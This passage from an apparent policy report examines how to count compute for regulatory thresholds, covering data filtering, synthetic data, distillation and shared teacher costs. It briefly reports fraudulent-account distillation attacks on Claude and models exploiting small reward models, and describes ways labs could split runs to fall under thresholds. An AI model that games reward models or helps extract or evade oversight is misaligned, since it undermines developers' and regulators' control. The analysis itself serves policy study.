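Essential AI used the same method in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) to label pages in more detail, with 12 categories including subject, page type and depth of reasoning. A model with 32 billion parameters first labelled a sample of 104.6 million pages. At its measured speed of 1.4 pages per second per chip, one pass over the sample takes about 21,000 chip-hours. Essential AI then fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on those labels. The smaller model ran 50 times faster and labelled all 23.6 billion pages in about 90,000 hours on AMD's MI300X chip. Labelling them all with the larger model would have taken about 4.7 million chip-hours, more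 than DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training.

Labelling the whole corpus took 3.2% as many chip-hours as training V3, but only 0.7% as many operations, based on the roughly 2.4 × 10^22 operations that a model with 0.5 billion parameters needs to read 24 trillion tokens. The percentages differ mostly because training runs usually get more operations out of each chip-hour than this kind of labelling does.

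### Testing the filters

Choosing the filters can take more compute than running them. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to compare versions of their dataset, which took about 80,000 H100 hours, 13 times as many as scoring the corpus. For each version, they trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on different random samples and averaged the two models' scores.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran 416 such experiments on subsets of a 240-trillion-token pool. They found that small models are a fairly good guide to which data will suit larger ones. Across ten curation methods, scores for models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for models with 6.9 billion. A run took 26 H100 hours at the smaller size and 3,700 at the larger.

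Developers can also save computation by adding candidate data late in training instead of starting each test from scratch. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that this cut a test from about 1,200 H100 hours to 110. But the method requires a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training that model at the same speed takes about 13,000 H100 hours, so the method saves computation only after about a dozen tests.

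The counting rules could treat testing and filtering differently. Under the EU's exemption for research, a developer that repeated Penedo and colleagues' work might count the 6,000 hours of scoring and leave out the 80,000 hours of tests. Casper and colleagues would have a good case for counting both, because the tests were done to build a particular dataset. Under either rule, the developer would need records that separate testing from scoring.

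### MiniPile and dataset compression

Casper and colleagues use MiniPile as their example of dataset compression. Kaddour (2023, *The MiniPile Challenge for Data-Efficient Language Models*) made it from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, code and scientific text. The aim was to give researchers without supercomputers a varied dataset they could train on quickly.

Kaddour first used a model called E5-Large to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places documents with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then sorted the documents into 220 clusters by grouping each one with its nearest centre. Kaddour looked at ten documents from each cluster, the five closest to the centre and the five furthest away, and discarded 38 clusters that contained near-duplicates, pornography, navigation menus, product specifications and long lists of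 names. A sample from the remaining clusters gave 1 million training documents, about 6 gigabytes, or less than 1% of the original.

To test the result, Kaddour trained two older types of language model, BERT and T5, on MiniPile and compared them with published versions. BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was 1.9% lower than that of the published version, which had trained on 2.6 times as much data. T5 scored 38.5 on a set of written instructions, compared with 41.0 for the published version, which had trained on 745 times as much data. The gap was larger on some individual tests. On CoLA, a GLUE test of whether sentences are grammatical, BERT scored 45.0, compared with 56.5 for the published version.

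These results show that a small dataset can be enough for such models, but not that the clustering helped. Kaddour notes that other researchers got slightly better results with random samples of C4, a filtered web dataset. If random sampling does as well, the embedding step added cost with little benefit.

Compressing the dataset probably took a substantial amount of computation compared with training BERT on the result, and may have taken more. Kaddour trained BERT for 54 hours on one Nvidia RTX 3090, which can do at most about 2.8 × 10^19 operations in that time. E5-Large has roughly 330 million parameters and the Pile contains roughly 200 billion tokens, so reading only a quarter of the Pile would have taken E5-Large about 3.3 × 10^19 operations.

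Larger projects have since used classifiers to cut down datasets. Li and colleagues reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6%. They also tested semantic deduplication, which uses embeddings to remove documents with similar content, but chose a simple classifier for the final dataset. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Heavy selection can therefore work for models much larger than BERT, though much of what they discarded was junk or duplicate text.

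### Data written by models

Dataset costs can get large when much of the data is synthetic. Making phi-4's dataset took compute equal to about 25% of that used for pre-training, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case because so much of the training text was synthetic. The figure is much higher for some newer research models.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens based mainly on Wikipedia articles. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 H100 hours, and pre-training a model with about 600 million parameters on it took 843. The researchers trained four models on the corpus and assigned a quarter of its hours to each. That share, 1,536 hours, is 1.8 times the hours spent pre-training the 600-million-parameter model. These figures exclude the 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini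 2.5 Pro that supplied examples for training the generators.

The ratio is high largely because the student is small. Training a model takes three times as many operations per parameter as running it, so generating data with a model of G parameters takes about G/(3N) times as much compute as training a student of N parameters on that data once. SYNTH's main generator has 12 billion parameters, which gives a ratio of 6.7 for a 600-million-parameter student. If the student were DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, the ratio with the same generator would be about 0.11. These figures leave out the text the generator reads and any discarded output, and training on the same data more than once would lower them.

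*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a generator to produce new text from a limited stock of human writing. The whole process took 5.0 times as many chip-hours as training on repeated copies of the human text for a model with 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as many for one with 1.1 billion. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), annotating a whole pre-training corpus took eight H100 chips about three days, or 576 chip-hours, and the same labels would serve a model of any size.

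Developers can also make synthetic data with much less compute by choosing a better method. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a large dataset that took about 14,700 H100 hours to generate. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, took 24 times as much compute to produce fewer tokens. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as long as one with about 1 billion, and produced worse data in most cases.

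Checking synthetic data may cost more than writing it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives costs for two sets of synthetic answers used in post-training. For the first, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers for about $16, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged them for $1,053. For the second, writing cost $13 and judging cost $2,112. A rule that counted only the cost of writing synthetic data would leave out about 99% of these costs.

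The table compares some of these costs with two kinds of training run. The first is the training of a small model that researchers ran on the data. For the first three rows, its training time is estimated from the speeds that Li and colleagues report for models of similar size. The second is DeepSeek-V3's training, measured in reported chip time, which shows how the same work compares with a much larger run. As far as anyone has disclosed, DeepSeek did not use these datasets.

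| Data work | Chip-hours | Multiple of a small model's training | Share of DeepSeek-V3's chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring pages for FineWeb-Edu | 6,000 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| Testing filters for FineWeb | 80,000 | 24 | 2.9% |
| Labelling Essential-Web | 90,000 | About 20 | 3.2% |
| Producing SYNTH | 6,145 | 7.3 | 0.2% |

V3's data work could have cost more than any of these, because DeepSeek's total excludes experiments on data. Research papers often leave out the same items. *Search From the Start* (2026), for example, reports about 2,560 chip-hours of pre-training and says this excludes annotation and most of the experiments.

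### Human work and licences

Paying people to write a model's training text would cost far more than any of this computation. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to recreate the datasets of 64 language models. They assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This gives

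$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.002 per word,

or about $2.1 billion per trillion words.

Kandpal and Raffel chose these assumptions to keep the estimate low. Writing thirty words a minute leaves no time for thought or research. By their method, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, while the publisher spent $32 million on its 15th edition, excluding printing. Even with these assumptions, the estimated cost of writing the training text was at least ten times the cost of training for every model they studied. It was about 300 times the training cost for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3.

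They argue that developers should pay writers, but developers took most of this text from the web for free. Under Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources, that text adds nothing to the total. Leaving it out seems right for a development cost. Counting the writers' unpaid labour would add far more than any other item, and the total would mostly reflect how many words the dataset contained. Such a total might be useful in a dispute over compensation, but it wouldn't help a regulator compare models trained on similar amounts of text.

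Licences and commissioned work are different because the developer pays for them. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements with publishers such as Wiley and Vox Media and with the platform Reddit, but they don't give prices. A single hypothetical licence at $50 million would cost nine times as much as V3's reported training. It would add nothing to a count of operations, so including all data work may change a total in dollars much more than a total in compute.

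More human work doesn't always produce better data. Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing training text. A simple classifier based on single words and word pairs did better than the other classifiers they tried.

### What better data saves

The clearest evidence on savings comes from experiments that train identical models on different data. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on about 280 billion tokens each, changing only details of the classifier that selected the text. The models' MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44%. All these models would have the same training compute under a narrow count.

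Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while an identical model needed about 300 billion tokens from Matrix, the next-best dataset on that test. For a model with 1.71 billion parameters, the difference is about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 2,500 H100 hours. Scoring the corpus took 6,000 H100 hours, so it wouldn't have been worthwhile for that one model. For a run of V3's size, scoring would save more compute than it used if it reduced training by more than 0.2%. Even counting the 80,000 hours of tests, a reduction of just over 3% would be enough.

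*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports much larger savings. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on rewritten web text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a 7.7-fold reduction that saves about 7.5 × 10^21 operations. The rewriting probably took little compute by comparison, because rewriting models with more than 3 billion parameters brought little further benefit. A 3-billion-parameter model would have used about 2.8 × 10^20 operations to read and write all 23.2 billion tokens, or 4% of the saving. But the study comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The company also rewrote pages it had already selected for quality, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the whole gain.

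A saving measured on small models may also shrink at the frontier. *Ultra-FineWeb* reports that FineWeb-Edu beat the less strictly filtered FineWeb on a common-sense test after 8 billion tokens of training, but FineWeb was ahead on that test and several others after 380 billion. Supply is another limit, since V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 11 times as many as FineWeb-Edu contains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a more cautious estimate, that better datasets have reduced the compute needed for a given result about threefold.

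### Why adding the cost doesn't restore the link to capability

Suppose a model needs C operations to reach some level of capability on ordinary data. Better data reduces this by a factor of s, and the data work costs a fraction c of the shorter run. A full count then gives

(C/s) × (1 + c).

This equals C, the total on ordinary data, when c is s − 1. To cancel a threefold saving, the data work would have to cost twice as much as the training run. If it costs 3% of the run, as the filtering work above would for a model of V3's size, including it raises the total only from 33% of C to 34%. Even phi-4's 25% would cancel a saving of at most 1.25-fold.

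For small models, the two sides may come closer to balancing. *It's All Training* compared its 600-million-parameter model, trained on SYNTH, with an identical one trained on Wikipedia. The two used similar amounts of pre-training compute, but the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests. It cost 2.5 times as much as the Wikipedia model when its share of the data work was included, so a full count would at least rank the more capable model higher.

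That agreement isn't dependable, because using more compute to prepare data often doesn't make the data better. Li and colleagues compared two programs for extracting text from web pages and got similar results from both, though one ran eight times faster. Removing more duplicates made FineWeb worse, and larger generators usually didn't improve the data in the FinePhrase experiments. Adding the operations used to prepare data would therefore sometimes make a model look more capable because its developer had wasted compute.

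*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves distilled models out of its analysis of compute and capability because distillation and large amounts of synthetic data might distort the relationship between the two. Dropping such models is reasonable in a statistical study, but a regulator can't ignore them.

These findings weaken part of each side's case. Supporters of the narrow count are right that leaving out filtering changes a frontier model's total very little, but this doesn't show that the total predicts capability well. Supporters of the full count are right that anyone repeating a project has to budget for dataset work, including the tests. Their argument about evasion is weaker for filtering, because a lab has good reason to filter its data whether or not a law counts the work.

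Suppose better data cuts the operations needed to train a model of a given capability from 1.5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. Adding 3% for the data work brings the total to 5.15 × 10^25, about half of California's threshold. To cover such a model, legislators would have to lower the threshold as data improved or have the model tested directly.

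## How much a student model owes to its teacher's training

Training a teacher can take far more computation than any of this dataset work. In the invented example of a 10-billion-parameter student and a 100-billion-parameter teacher, training the teacher took 50 times as much computation as training the student. Whether to add all of that computation to the student's total depends partly on how much the student gains from the teacher's training, which researchers have begun to measure.

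### How distillation works

In ordinary pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup". The model's error is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to "cup". The error is smallest when q is 1, so training pushes q toward 1, even though "mug" would have been nearly as good.

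With soft labels, a teacher reads the same text and supplies its own probabilities. For simplicity, imagine that only three words are possible and that the teacher gives 0.60 to "cup", 0.35 to "mug" and 0.05 to "sink". The student's error is then

−(0.60 × ln q(cup) + 0.35 × ln q(mug) + 0.05 × ln q(sink)).

If the student's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the error is 1.03. The error reaches its minimum of 0.82 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns something about all three words from a single position in the text.

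A student can also train on text the teacher has written, as if it were human text. The student then doesn't get the probabilities of the words the teacher didn't choose, but the developer needs only the teacher's finished answers and can discard the wrong ones before training. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers this way.

Many developers now use on-policy distillation, which trains the student on answers it generates itself. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in the student's answer. Training makes the student more likely to produce tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to produce those to which it gave a lower one. The training therefore corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

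In every version, the developer trains the teacher once, no matter how many students learn from it, but the cost of running the teacher grows with the amount of text it processes or generates.

### Distillation at equal total compute

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when distillation makes better use of computation than ordinary training. The team, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Teachers and students were trained on different parts of the dataset, and students learned only from soft labels.

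In one set of experiments, six teachers ranging from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters each taught students of many sizes. In another, the team kept four students fixed and varied the size and training data of their teachers. A final set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. The team judged the students by their error in predicting new text.

A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's prediction error. Two teachers with the same error were equally useful, even if one had taken much more computation to train. Counting the teacher's training operations would therefore add more to the student's total if the teacher had been trained inefficiently.

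The study's formula for total compute has a switch for each of the teacher's costs. With the usual approximation of 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it, the formula is

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T.

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The switch a is 1 if the total includes running the teacher and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact count of operations per token, because the factors 2 and 6 are less accurate for small models that process long texts.

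The table applies the formula to the invented student, assuming that the teacher supplies soft labels for all 2 trillion tokens of the student's training text.

| Situation | a | b | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher and its saved soft labels already exist | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| The teacher exists but has to label the text | 1 | 0 | 5.2 × 10^23 |
| The developer trains a teacher and reuses its labels for many students | 0 | 1 | 6.1 × 10^24 |
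| The developer trains and runs a teacher for this student alone | 1 | 1 | 6.5 × 10^24 |

When b was 0, distillation gave a better student than ordinary training with the same total compute, up to a budget that rose with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, ordinary training caught up. When b was 1, ordinary training gave the better student except at very large budgets, where the two were about equal. Busbridge and colleagues therefore advise a developer that wants one model and has no teacher to train the model directly.

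The result can change if the teacher has other uses. A lab may sell access to the teacher or use it to train a family of smaller models, in which case distillation may take less computation than training each model separately. The switches can also be set between 0 and 1 to count a share of the teacher's training toward the student, but the study gives no rule for choosing the share.

The comparison assumes that the developer has enough text. The hypothetical student would have to train on about 109 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^24 operations in ordinary training, more than seven times as many tokens as FineWeb contains. A developer with less text might get a better student through distillation, even counting the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation did well when the student had a modest number of tokens to train on.

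They also worked out how best to divide a computing budget between the two models when the teacher serves only one student. For students with at least 10 billion parameters and budgets of at least 10^25 operations, the best division was about a third each for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. The full total would then be about three times the computation used in the student's own training run. In the invented example it is 54 times, because the teacher's training takes 92% of the total. A lab trying to save computation wouldn't train such a large teacher for one student, so a ratio that high suggests the teacher had other uses.

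These results come from models that are small by frontier standards, and those for the largest budgets in the study are extrapolated. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on generated text too, but they didn't test this. They measured how well students predict ordinary web text, which is a poor guide to skills such as mathematical reasoning.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

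Busbridge and colleagues found that improving a teacher helps its student only up to a point, after which further improvement makes the student worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. They showed it with small neural networks that learned a puzzle with easy and hard cases. As they made the teacher larger, the student got better and then worse. The same thing happened when they kept the teacher's size fixed and gave it more training data.

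The proposed explanation is that a very capable teacher learns patterns that a small student cannot represent, which weakens the signal about the patterns the student could have learned. In the experiment that increased the teacher's training data, each increase added operations to the teacher's training, and past a certain point the student got worse. Adding all of the teacher's compute to the student's total would therefore make the student look more capable when its performance was actually declining.

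Similar mismatches occur with written reasoning. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares many teacher-student pairs and finds that models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. Teachers from unfamiliar model families also tended to teach less well. But total parameters are only a rough guide to training compute. The largest teacher is presumably DeepSeek-R1, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the gap in compute may be much smaller than the gap in size.

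*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives some reason not to overstate the capacity gap. When one teacher performed much better than another, its students usually did at least as well as the other's, even where there were signs of a gap. The exceptions were mostly tasks where distillation didn't help much. Developers can also test several teachers on a small scale and avoid the worst matches.

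A better teacher is therefore often worth having, but the benefit to the student doesn't rise in step with the teacher's training compute.

### From Behemoth to teams of specialists

Meta trained Behemoth, an early frontier example of a large teacher, alongside one of its students, Llama 4 Maverick. Training the two together can save computation because a teacher in training already calculates probabilities for every token in its training text, and the developer can reuse them if the student is trained on the same text. Running the teacher for the student then takes almost no extra computation, though training the teacher still takes as much as before.

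By 2026, several developers were also using copies of one pre-trained model as teachers. They trained each copy in a different subject, then used the copies to teach their combined skills to a single student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites several frontier developers that have adopted the approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler version with two experts, one for reasoning and long tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

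*Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, describes the process in detail. Motif pre-trained a model on about 12.5 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on general examples. It then trained this model into seven specialist teachers, six through reinforcement learning and one, for software engineering, through more fine-tuning. Finally, the general model wrote answers to prompts from each subject, and the specialist in that subject scored them token by token.

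The model uses 13.2 billion parameters per token, so pre-training took about 6 × (1.32 × 10^10) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^23 operations. Combining the specialists probably took far less. Each update used 512 answers of up to 163,840 tokens, or at most 84 million tokens. Generating an answer, running the teacher on it and training the student on it take about 10 operations per parameter per token in total. An update therefore took at most about 1.1 × 10^19 operations, not counting the extra computation that very long texts require. Motif doesn't state the number of updates, but 1,000 of them would add only about 1% to the pre-training compute.

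Training the specialists could easily have taken several times as much compute as combining them. The six reinforcement-learning runs used up to 1,152 answers per update. Before those runs, the model attempted each candidate problem four to eight times so that Motif could drop problems that were too easy or too hard. Motif plots the specialists' rewards against the compute used to train them, so it evidently recorded that compute.

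Using more specialist teachers needn't make the combining stage more expensive, though each one adds to the cost of training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, but only one of them reads any given answer, so the cost of running them depends on the number of answers. For Nvidia's newer model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the combining stage ran on 128 nodes of GB200 chips, but calculating a total would also require the number of hours it ran.

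This way of working makes the counting rule matter more. Suppose a lab pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. If the lab instead splits the reinforcement learning evenly among four specialists and combines them into a student with another 2 × 10^24 operations, a narrow count gives 9 × 10^25 for each specialist and 8.2 × 10^25 for the student. The lab has used slightly more operations in total, but none of its models is above the threshold under that count. The EU's exemption for training parent models would also leave out the specialists' reinforcement learning.

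### How much of a specialist's skill carries over

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also from Nvidia, gives unusually clear evidence of what a student gains. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist teachers and combined them in two rounds. Some second-round teachers started from the model the first round produced. The table compares the student's scores before and after both rounds with the relevant teacher's.

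| Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| HLE (difficult academic questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

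On the command-line tasks, the student overtook its teacher, perhaps because it had also learned useful skills from the office-work teacher. On the academic questions, it closed only a sixth of the gap with its teacher. Nvidia suggests this is because the reasoning teacher had learned from a large set of examples the student had never seen. In on-policy distillation, a teacher can only respond to what the student writes, so it has trouble passing on ideas the student never produces.

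Small changes in method also made a large difference, even though the teacher's training cost stayed the same. On GDPval, a test of professional work, the student started at 28.9 and the teacher scored 49.5. Distillation alone raised the student to 35.3. When Nvidia first gave the student a little training on the teacher's kind of data, it reached 46.7 after distillation, a gain nearly three times as large.

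This unevenness across skills is a reason not to convert a specialist's operations into a fixed amount of student capability, but it is a weaker reason to leave them out of the count. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a model also helps with some skills much more than others, and California and the EU count all of it.

### Reward models

Reward models usually score or rank whole answers and don't supply a probability for each token. A reward model is cheap to build if it is much smaller than the model it grades, but a capable model can learn to exploit a small one's weaknesses and get high scores for poor answers. Nvidia saw this happen more as its models improved, so it built a reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. It then trained a chat specialist against that reward model and used that specialist as one of Ultra's teachers.

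Such a reward model adds no pre-training run to the total, because it starts from a model the lab has already counted. The lab only needs to add the cost of training it further and running it. Nvidia's reward model can judge answers by different written principles without retraining, so the company can use it for several rounds of work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A reward model can therefore matter a great deal to the result, even though none of its weights end up in the released model.

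### Teachers that belong to someone else

A developer can learn from another company's model by downloading it or by paying for its answers. In a February 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum treats distillation as authorised when it is done within a company or from an open model whose licence permits it. It contrasts this with extracting capabilities from a model without the owner's permission.

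Nvidia used open models heavily. It fine-tuned its reasoning teacher on 40 billion generated tokens, of which about 37 billion covered science, mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's V4 models wrote most of the answers in these subjects. The largest, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token, so generating 37 billion tokens with it would take about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, not counting rejected answers, or about a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia could estimate this figure because it knew the model's size and how much text it had kept.

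A company that buys a teacher model's answers through an API, a paid connection to a model on its owner's computers, can estimate the teacher's costs only from its bill. That bill is a poor guide to the cost of running or training the teacher.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange cost 5 cents, the hypothetical price used earlier for MiniMax, and averaged 2,000 tokens, the three companies would have paid $800,000 for 32 billion tokens, nearly as much text as Nvidia used to fine-tune its reasoning teacher.

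Converting an API bill into operations could give a badly wrong answer. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price for training compute, $800,000 would pay for about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. But a model that used 100 billion parameters per token could generate 32 billion tokens with 6.4 × 10^21 operations, about 180 times fewer. The real ratio depends on the model's size, the price and how much input text the model processed, and the model's owner doesn't publish all of these.

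The Frontier Model Forum notes that the capability of a student trained on extracted answers depends partly on how many answers its developer obtains and how much compute the developer has to train on them. A regulator could ask the developer for both figures. The teacher's training compute is also relevant, but the teacher's owner has little reason to help a competitor report it.

### Full, partial or no inclusion

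For a large teacher with its own pre-training run, the most informative number is the compute needed to train an equally good model of the same size without a teacher. The study by Busbridge and colleagues suggests that this number lies between the narrow count and the full one. With a suitable teacher and a moderate budget, a student does better than a model trained directly with the compute of the student's own run, so the narrow count is too low. When the teacher's training is included, direct training does at least as well for the same total compute, provided there is enough text, which makes the full count usually too high.

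For the invented student, the two counts are 1.2 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reusing an earlier model could reduce compute by a factor of up to about ten, so training an equivalent model directly would take at most about 1.2 × 10^24. The full count is over five times that. A regulator could still use the full count to decide which students to test, since it would seldom miss a capable one, but it would also select many weak students of large teachers.

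Counting a fraction of the teacher's training operations would be more accurate on average than counting all or none of them, but no study supports a particular fraction. The right fraction depends on the teacher's prediction error, the sizes of both models, the amount of text and the method of distillation. A legislature could choose a fraction for convenience, but a lab could then choose the teacher and method that gained the most capability per counted operation.

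The case for counting all of a teacher's training is strongest for specialists trained from the same base as the student. The base is counted once, and the rest is reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that would have counted if the lab had applied it directly to the student. A lab usually trains specialists for one model and has records of the work. Counting their training would also remove any advantage from splitting one long run into several branches, though it would sometimes include a specialist from which the student learned little.

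Leaving out the teacher's training is easiest to defend when a newcomer could download the teacher, or when the teacher contributed very little, as GPT-4o did to Tülu. When a private teacher supplied soft labels for most of a student's training text, counting zero is almost certainly less accurate than a rough estimate.

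## Dividing the cost of a dataset or teacher that several models share

A lab that builds a large teacher will often train several students from it, and may also use one filtered dataset for several models. If all of that shared computation is added to every model's total, it is counted many times, but leaving it out of every total means most of the computation is unassigned. The alternatives all divide it among the models, and the method of division can change a student's total severalfold.

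### One student under each rule

Suppose a lab trains a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using a teacher with 400 billion parameters that was trained on 35 trillion tokens. The teacher supplies soft labels for all of the student's tokens. It also generates 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, of which the lab keeps 1 trillion for the student. To choose the human-written text, the lab runs a classifier with 1 billion parameters over 100 trillion tokens of web pages. The table applies the usual approximations of 6 operations per parameter per token for training a model and 2 for running it.

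| Work | Operations | Narrow count | Erben and colleagues | EU guidelines | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running the teacher for soft labels | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic text | 8 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering the web pages | 2 × 10^23 | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 8.4 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
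| **Student's total** | | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.65 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The student is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the narrow count and above it on all the others. Without soft labels, the EU count would still be 1.45 × 10^25. Only the full count puts the student above California's threshold of 10^26, although neither model's own training reaches that figure.

The full count can also give absurd results. If the lab trained a phone-sized model with 1 billion parameters on the same text and soft labels, its training run would take 9 × 10^22 operations. Its full count would be 1.04 × 10^26, so a law that used the full count would treat it as a frontier model.

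### Four students and one teacher

Now suppose the lab trains four students of the same size, each with its own text, soft labels and synthetic data. Each student takes 2.65 × 10^25 operations apart from the teacher's training. With that training included, the lab uses 1.9 × 10^26 operations in all. The table compares five ways to count the teacher's training toward each student's total.

| Method | Each student's total | Sum for the four students | Effect of training more students |
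|---|---|---|---|
| Charge every student in full | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 | None |
| Charge the first student only | 1.1 × 10^26 for the first, 2.65 × 10^25 for the others | 1.9 × 10^26 | None |
| Split equally | 4.75 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | Each total falls |
| Split by use of the teacher | 4.75 × 10^25 if all use it equally | 1.9 × 10^26 | Each total falls |
| Charge only the added cost | 2.65 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 | None |

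Full charging is the only method that double-counts. Under it, the four totals add up to 2.3 times what the lab used, because each total includes all of the teacher's training.

Assigning the teacher's full cost to the first student avoids double counting, but it makes each student's total depend on the order of training. A second student identical to the first could have a total only a quarter as large. A lab could also distil a throwaway model first and assign the teacher's full cost to that model.

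With an equal split among n students, each student's total is

(2.65 + 8.4/n) × 10^25.

With one student, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but training a second brings both students' totals to 6.85 × 10^25, below California's threshold. A lab could lower the original student's total further with little extra compute. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens with soft labels takes less than 10^21 operations, including those used to generate the labels. Training ninety-nine such models would take less than 10^23 operations and cut the original student's share of the teacher's training compute from 8.4 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^23.

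Splitting the cost by use would prevent that trick, since the throwaway models need very few of the teacher's tokens. In the example, each student needs 25 trillion tokens from the teacher, 15 trillion labelled and 10 trillion written. But many labs also sell access to their large models. If customers used another 900 trillion tokens, each student's share would drop from a quarter of the teacher's training to 2.5%, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations. The lab can't calculate the final shares until it retires the teacher, which is too late for a law that requires a figure before release.

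This method counts toward each student only the operations the lab would have saved by not training that student, so it leaves the teacher's 8.4 × 10^25 operations out of the students' totals. That is reasonable if the teacher is a product with its own total, but harder to defend if the lab built the teacher only to train the four students, because dropping all four would then have saved the teacher's operations as well.

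Datasets raise the same problem. If all four students trained on the same text and the lab saved the soft labels, the lab would use only 1.29 × 10^26 operations in total. Splitting everything shared equally would give each student 3.2 × 10^25 operations. A fourth student would add only the compute for its own training run, the same as the narrow count. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate private data in the total of a model trained on it, and its instructions for estimating compute don't provide for dividing that amount, so each of the four students would apparently have to count the compute used to generate the shared synthetic text in full.

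Saving the labels may not be practical, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, saving all the probabilities would take about 3 million terabytes. A lab would probably keep only the few most likely tokens at each position, or run the teacher again for each student. Whether the soft labels are a shared cost therefore depends partly on the price of storage.

### Shared processes in life-cycle assessment

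Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Assessors often have to divide the effects of a shared process between its products, such as petrol and diesel made at the same refinery. The main rules are in the international standard ISO 14044, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO 14044* (2009).

The standard requires a study's boundary to fit its stated goal. Analysts may leave out a process only if doing so doesn't significantly change the conclusions, and they must explain why. They often use a cut-off, such as including enough inputs to cover a set percentage of the product's mass. Under the standard, they should also consider energy and environmental significance, because mass alone can miss important inputs.

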